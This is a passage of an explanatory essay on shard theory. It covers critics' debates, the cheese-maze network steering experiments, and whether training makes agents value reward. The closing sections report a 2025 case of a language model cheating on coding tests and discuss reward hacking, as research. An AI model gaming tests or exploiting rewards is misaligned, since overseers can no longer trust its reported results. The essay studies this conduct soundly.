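Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who thought shard theory was a big improvement on earlier models, complained that it had a "big hole in the middle". The theory starts with simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, and ends with competing shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. Kokotajlo wanted to know what happens in between. Researchers had always expected an AI to begin as a crude collection of rules and end up as a rational agent, without knowing how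 it would get there. He thought shard theory left the same question unanswered about the shards inside the agent.

Turner replied with passages from the 2022 account of how a baby learns to get juice. Once the baby can predict what its movements will do, reward can strengthen a rule like "if this movement will bring the juice into view, make it". Many such rules add up to a crude planner. A baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither, so training discourages plans that keep changing. This explains why a learner would benefit from consistent plans, but not how the shards manage to agree on one. The account says only that "somehow" the plan has to be coherent. Turner agreed that there was "a substantial gap". He said he had some unpublished ideas and was working on pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for how an agent made of shards might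 plan and reflect.

Chan gives a partial answer in his summary. He took shard theory to claim that shards that plan ahead will gradually take over. For example, a shard for staying healthy might steer a person away from the candy store, so the candy shard never becomes active there and never gets stronger, while the health shard keeps gaining strength. This explains how a planning shard could win, but it assumes that one already exists. Chan was also unsure whether the shards would fight for control or merge.

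In March 2024, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo wrote that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly restated an assumption common among machine learning researchers, that a neural network is a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He was interested in how heuristics combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed units, an idea he traced to Marvin Minsky's book *Society of Mind*. For example, ordinary concern for other people might develop into a commitment to maximize everyone's welfare. The original shard theory post described most shards as optimizers only in the sense that bacteria and thermostats are. Ngo thought that shard theorists were so determined to refute the view of AI as a rational maximizer that they ignored how rational agents could emerge from shards.

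Turner denied ignoring the question and pointed to the diamond story, in which the shards settle on a single set of goals. He also said Ngo had misread the theory. He thought the phrase "a set of heuristics" suggested a collection of shallow statistical rules, while he was interested in how interlocking heuristics gradually build up intelligence.

He then explained that he had not written more because he "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. Some people told him that everyone already knew what he was saying, or that they had thought of it long ago, and he felt they hadn't understood it. He also felt that he was failing to get many of his intuitions across. Further theory seemed less important while he hadn't confirmed his basic suspicion that real networks develop several shards for different situations. So he stopped posting much and turned to experiments,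 starting with the maze-running network.

This decision was reasonable, because a detailed theory of how shards combine would be of little use if networks didn't have shards. But it left Kokotajlo's question unanswered. Turner had admitted the gap to Kokotajlo, and in his reply to Ngo he defended what he had meant by the theory but didn't fill the gap. Pope's June 2023 interview with AXRP came too early to answer Ngo.

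### Whether shards become a single maximizer

The gap matters for safety because an agent made of shards might not stay that way. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, asked Turner whether such an agent would eventually become something like an expected-utility maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest average score on a single utility function. Turner thought a wide range of these agents would, but he called this "a somewhat mild statement".

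Turner's reason was the one behind the values handshake, that shards do better when they stop interfering with each other. He added that the shards would reject any utility function they could foresee leading to results they disliked. For example, an agent that cared about dogs and diamonds would not adopt one that led it to fill the universe with tiny objects that barely counted as either. He also thought the agent would concentrate on being consistent in situations it expected to meet, and not waste computing power on strange ones.

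Dai thought that full maximization was still the best guess, since it would keep the shards from interfering with each other even in unforeseen situations. He worried that the shards might choose a bad utility function by mistake, since individual shards may not be very smart, or choose one that suited the AI but not people. He also worried that competition with other AIs might force them to become maximizers before they were ready.

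Turner's argument applies only to consequences the shards can foresee, so it doesn't rule out the mistakes Dai described. It also doesn't show that the AI's values would suit people; Turner left that to the earlier training. The exchange also makes the theory harder to test. If an advanced AI turned out to maximize a single utility function, Turner could say that its shards had reached a settlement. To check this, researchers would have to trace the function back to values the AI had acquired earlier in training.

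Readers were still unsure about this in March 2026, when a LessWrong user posted *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* Chain-of-thought agents are AI systems that write out their reasoning before they act, and the user hoped this reasoning would help people re-evaluate Chan's nine theses. One commenter thought shard theory described current language models fairly well, since they aren't maximizers and don't treat reward as their goal. But the commenter called it "dangerously incomplete" as an account of future systems, because it doesn't rule out that more intelligence and reflection would change both. Another commenter had long argued that a planning shard would take control. This seemed to be an objection to the theory until Chan listed it as one of the theses, and the commenter asked whether shard theory was only meant to describe an intermediate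 stage.

The commenters argued from general considerations and didn't examine any model's written reasoning, though evidence from current models might not have resolved the dispute anyway. Another LessWrong critic had argued that nobody can say whether an AI with general human-level abilities will be made of shards until researchers have studied one or developed a formal theory of how it would think. That goes too far if it means that current models provide no evidence, because Turner's claims about how reward shapes a network apply to them too. But Turner expects the shards to reach a settlement once an AI can reflect on and modify itself, and researchers can't learn what that settlement would be from a network that lacks those abilities.

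## What human genetics, a maze-running network and reward-seeking show

### Heritable values

In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, argued that shard theory is a relatively "blank slate" theory of values because it assumes that most of the brain starts out close to random. He said genetics research contradicts the theory, and listed studies finding that political, religious and moral values are all partly heritable. A 2015 review of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller estimated the heritability of political values at about 40%.

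Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the variants that differ between people. Suppose political views correlate at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. The simplest method doubles the difference between these correlations to get a heritability of 0.4. It attributes 0.1 to the home the twins share and the remaining 0.5 to everything else, including measurement error.

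This doesn't mean that genes fix 40% of anyone's politics, and it leaves open how genes have their effect. Turner had already answered a similar objection using mathematics as an example. Mathematical skill is probably heritable, but our distant ancestors had little use for it, so he doubted that evolution had encoded it in the genome. Genes might instead improve learning in the brain regions that people come to use for mathematics, or change how the neurons there first connect. He expected a similar explanation to work for inherited biases. Pope added that reward circuits must vary too, since otherwise breeders could not have domesticated foxes. A child who finds company unusually rewarding, for example, could grow up to value friendship more without any gene that represents friendship.

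Twin studies can't easily tell such cases apart from values that genes specify directly. Sasha Gusev, a critic of these studies, pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* that twin studies also count interactions between genes and the shared home as heritability. If a gene made children more religious only in religious families, its effect would look purely genetic. But Miller cited adoption studies and searches of whole genomes as well as twin studies.

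Miller's other evidence was that heritability often rises with age. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He thought shard theory implied that genes' influence should fade after birth. Pope disagreed, because reward circuits keep shaping a person throughout life. He compared this to an artificial agent that acts at random when training begins and only later reflects its reward function.

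Miller also disputed Turner's argument that genes can't directly make people fear death. Turner had reasoned that each brain learns the concept of death in its own way, so genes can't specify in advance where it will be. Miller replied that they don't need to, because genetic variation produces slightly different brains and natural selection keeps the ones that work, as it does with hearts and eyes. Pope answered that the difficulty applies only to inborn circuits that must connect to learned concepts, which a heart doesn't have to do. He said that this limits how genes can influence values but doesn't prevent them from doing so.

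The replies show that heritability doesn't refute shard theory, and Miller himself wrote that behavior genetics explains differences between people rather than how traits develop. But the theory predicts little about heritability. Pope said it doesn't strongly predict any particular level, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. One reader who liked the theory thought it would be incomplete until it described how genes influence the way values form. Turner said that if the brain did not start out mostly random, he would put less weight on his account of human values and look for other influences on them.

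### The maze experiment

Team Shard could test its ideas directly on artificial agents. In 2023 Turner, Peli Grietzer, Ulisse Mini and others studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes to find cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which showed that an agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when its rewards are correct. The network has 3.5 million parameters and sees a picture of the whole maze at every step. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and only one direct route leads to any square. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 area at the top right, and the network learned to reach it almost every time.

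The team then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. Sometimes the mouse went to the cheese, and sometimes it went towards the top right instead.

The team members wrote down predictions as they worked, and before publishing their results they invited other people to do the same. The questions included the probability that the network had a single goal, several goals that depended on context, or something stranger, and which features of a maze would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether the straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's behavior even after accounting for the number of steps.

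This was a good test because a conventional agent's behavior should depend only on the number of steps to the cheese. Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards that take longer to reach, and cheese just behind a wall may be 20 steps away. Turner expected straight-line distance to matter because the mouse was rewarded in training for moving towards nearby cheese, so a cheese shard should respond to cheese that looks close.

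The team fitted a logistic regression to the mouse's behavior in 8,000 mazes and checked it on 2,000 others. The team looked only at mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese and the route to the top right split. Using four distances, the regression correctly predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would.

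| Distance | Coefficient | Effect of a one-unit increase on the odds of getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | multiplied by 0.54 |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −1.084 | multiplied by 0.34 |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 | multiplied by 0.06 |
| Decision square to top-right 5×5 area, straight line | +1.326 | multiplied by 3.77 |

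Coefficients in a logistic regression act on the logarithm of the odds, so with a coefficient of −0.623, a one-unit increase in straight-line distance multiplies the odds of getting the cheese by e^−0.623, or about 0.54, if the other three distances stay the same. Odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, would fall to about 1.07 to 1, or 52%.

The strongest factor was how far the cheese was from the top right. In one maze the mouse detoured four squares for cheese on its way to the corner, but in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start. Turner's team described this as a cheese shard that is more active in situations like those where it earned rewards. One would also expect this pattern from most learning systems, which tend to work best on cases close to their training data.

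The positive coefficient surprised the team, who had expected the mouse to be less interested in cheese when the decision square was far from the training area. A reader warned that even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading when factors are correlated, and the team concluded from a follow-up analysis that this one was a statistical artifact.

The follow-up also weakened the result Turner had predicted. Straight-line distance and path distance to the cheese were correlated at 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "gets the cheese". Without the straight-line distance to the cheese, accuracy was still 81.7%. In another batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out made no difference.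 The team came to see the evidence for this factor as weak, and Turner said he should not have made it a headline result.

Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 networks trained with the cheese in areas of different sizes. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one, while the coefficients for the other two distances were negative in all 13. The straight-line result, which best distinguished shard theory from a conventional account, was therefore the least reliable of the three.

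### Inside the network

The team then looked for the parts of the network that made the mouse seek cheese. Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Eleven of them had high values where the cheese was, and these values moved when the team moved the cheese.

To test whether these channels mattered, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

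The team could also steer the mouse by setting just one of 32,768 values, in channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. This worked best for places near the route to the top right. Moving the cheese steered the mouse more reliably than changing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

In another experiment, the team recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference from its activity as the mouse moved. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the difference instead had almost no effect, which counted against the team's first idea that it represented a general desire for cheese. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it hid the cheese from the network, and further tests mostly supported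 him.

This makes it less clear that the team found a shard. A commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of the network's motivation and not just its belief about where the cheese is. An agent with one fixed goal would also go to the wrong place if someone changed its belief about where the goal was. The experiments show that the network uses the cheese's location and that people can exploit this to control it, but they don't show a separate computation that values cheese.

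The team also revised its count of the network's shards. It had expected two, one for cheese and one for the top-right corner, and at first treated other behavior as an exception. In one maze the mouse stopped far below the corner, and after finding several more cases like this, the team concluded that there were more than two shards. The team may be right, but a theory that can add a shard for each exception is hard to refute. The team admitted that a well-chosen single utility function might also fit the mouse's behavior. For example, the mouse might get some value from being near the corner and some from the cheese, without knowing that reaching the cheese ends the game. The team doubted that this would match the data but thought it deserved a fair test.

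These results all came from one small network, which the team picked because it looked interesting. The finding that the network had several goals also did little to distinguish shard theory from other views, since other people who submitted predictions had expected it too. Still, the project produced the kind of public, checkable result that Krakovna and others had asked for.

A 2024 follow-up put the same network in a maze with no walls to test where cheese affects its behavior. Without cheese, the mouse headed for the top right only near the edges and had no clear direction in the middle. Adding cheese strongly changed its behavior nearby but had little effect far away. The author then trained simple classifiers to detect from the network's activity whether the maze contained cheese. In most layers they were right every time, even when the mouse was far from the cheese. So the network's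 activity contains information about distant cheese, but this mostly doesn't affect what the mouse does.

This fits the idea that a shard is active only in some contexts. It also partly answers the commenter by distinguishing the information in the network from the network's behavior. But an agent that discounts distant rewards would also respond less to faraway cheese. In a maze without walls, straight-line distance and the number of steps are almost the same, so the experiment can't show which one matters.

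*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network that learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key and then a gem. The network used the same channels for all four, with different levels of activity for each. Before any changes were made to it, the network went for the blue key first 93% of the time when it could reach everything. Adding 4.8 to every value in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. If goals share channels in this way, researchers can't expect to find each shard in its own part of a network.

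### Would a stronger agent just find the cheese?

A commenter on the team's statistical analysis thought the network was too weak for people to learn much from it about smarter agents. The commenter predicted that as agents improved, describing them as finding the cheese would become simpler and more accurate than describing them as collections of shards. To test this, the commenter proposed training DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes. The commenter gave it a 50% chance of getting the cheese more than 90% of the time in the new mazes, and a 20% chance of getting it more than 99% of the time.

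Turner replied that the network was already strong, since it almost always succeeded in training and was at least four times larger than the task required. He said he would be somewhat surprised if DreamerV3 passed 90% and very surprised if it passed 99%. He added that an agent made of shards can plan ahead and consider consequences, so better planning alone would not count against his theory. They discussed a bet, but the exchange ended without one, and neither reported running the experiment.

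The critic also expected that a small change in training, such as sometimes putting the cheese in other parts of the maze, would be enough to produce a general cheese-seeker. Turner doubted this for many small changes, noting that even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 area sometimes went to the top right instead. But when the critic guessed that this network would get the cheese more than 95% of the time, Turner called it a "nice prediction" and pointed to the original results. He also agreed that scattering the cheese over 25 random squares had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

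*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has since introduced a better way to study this, a new version of the task in which the cheese is normally in the top-left corner but appears in a random place in a chosen fraction of mazes. Gradually raising that fraction shows how much variety an agent needs before it stops relying on the corner. This tests the critic's claim about training, but testing the claim about stronger agents requires comparing algorithms, as in the comparison with DreamerV3.

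Greater variety would help in the maze because going to the corner would no longer earn the reward. Another dispute was about whether the same process would eventually make reward itself an agent's goal.

### Does broad training select for reward-seeking?

Lawrence Chan, writing as LawrenceC, argued in his 2022 summary of shard theory that training on a wider range of tasks favors agents that pursue some representation of the reward itself, because fewer proxies for reward work on all the tasks. Chan accepted that agents do not always aim for reward. He compared the idea that they do to Newtonian mechanics, which is not fully true but works well in most situations.

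Turner replied that training can only strengthen what an agent actually does. He imagined a glitch in StarCraft that gives AlphaStar, an AI that plays the game, a million points of reward after 300 precise actions. A program that maximized reward would use the glitch. But if AlphaStar had even a one in ten chance of choosing each action correctly, it would complete the sequence once in 10^300 attempts. Since AlphaStar would never find the glitch, it would never be rewarded for using it. He added that AlphaStar might settle into its existing strategies and become even less likely to find the glitch.

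Chan's argument would be stronger if training continued until the agent had tried everything. Turner thought this made no sense for an AI acting in the real world, because an AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

Another commenter made a more modest version of the argument. Agents trained on Atari games still score well from new starting positions, so an agent might keep getting high reward in most situations even if it was pursuing something closely related to reward. Turner agreed that it would probably get more reward than a random agent, but he thought this was little evidence of what it valued. He gave a 2–5% chance that agents would end up making decisions mainly on the basis of reward or something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they would care at least somewhat about reward for its own sake.

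Turner and Chan disagreed more about how much agents would care about reward than about whether they would. Turner thought people partly care about reward, though he said he was confused about the human case. Miller had claimed that people constantly hack their own reward systems, for example by spending hours a day on social media. A reader replied that, as far as he knew, nobody has electrodes put into their brain's reward centers for fun, although many people know how pleasant it might be.

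The StarCraft example is convincing for an agent that learns only by trial and error, but less so for a language model, which may have read about glitches and can work out how to use one without first stumbling on it. The example also doesn't apply to reward mistakes that an agent encounters often, like those Wentworth described.

Cheating in current models does not settle how much they value reward. In the 2025 experiment, a language model learned to cheat even though only honest code earned reward in training. Chan's argument doesn't easily explain this result, but the result doesn't show that the model was indifferent to reward either. The model may have picked up a habit of cheating, or assumed that people wanted it to pass the tests.

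A model exploits a reward when it gets the reward in a way its designers did not intend, but it values reward only if it chooses actions because they lead to reward. To distinguish the two, researchers could take a model that cheats and tell it that only an honest solution will earn the reward this time. A model that valued reward would stop cheating if it believed them, while a model acting from habit might continue. Stopping would not prove that the model valued reward, since it might be following what it took to be an instruction. Researchers would also have to test whether it stopped doing the task properly when an unrelated action earned more reward.
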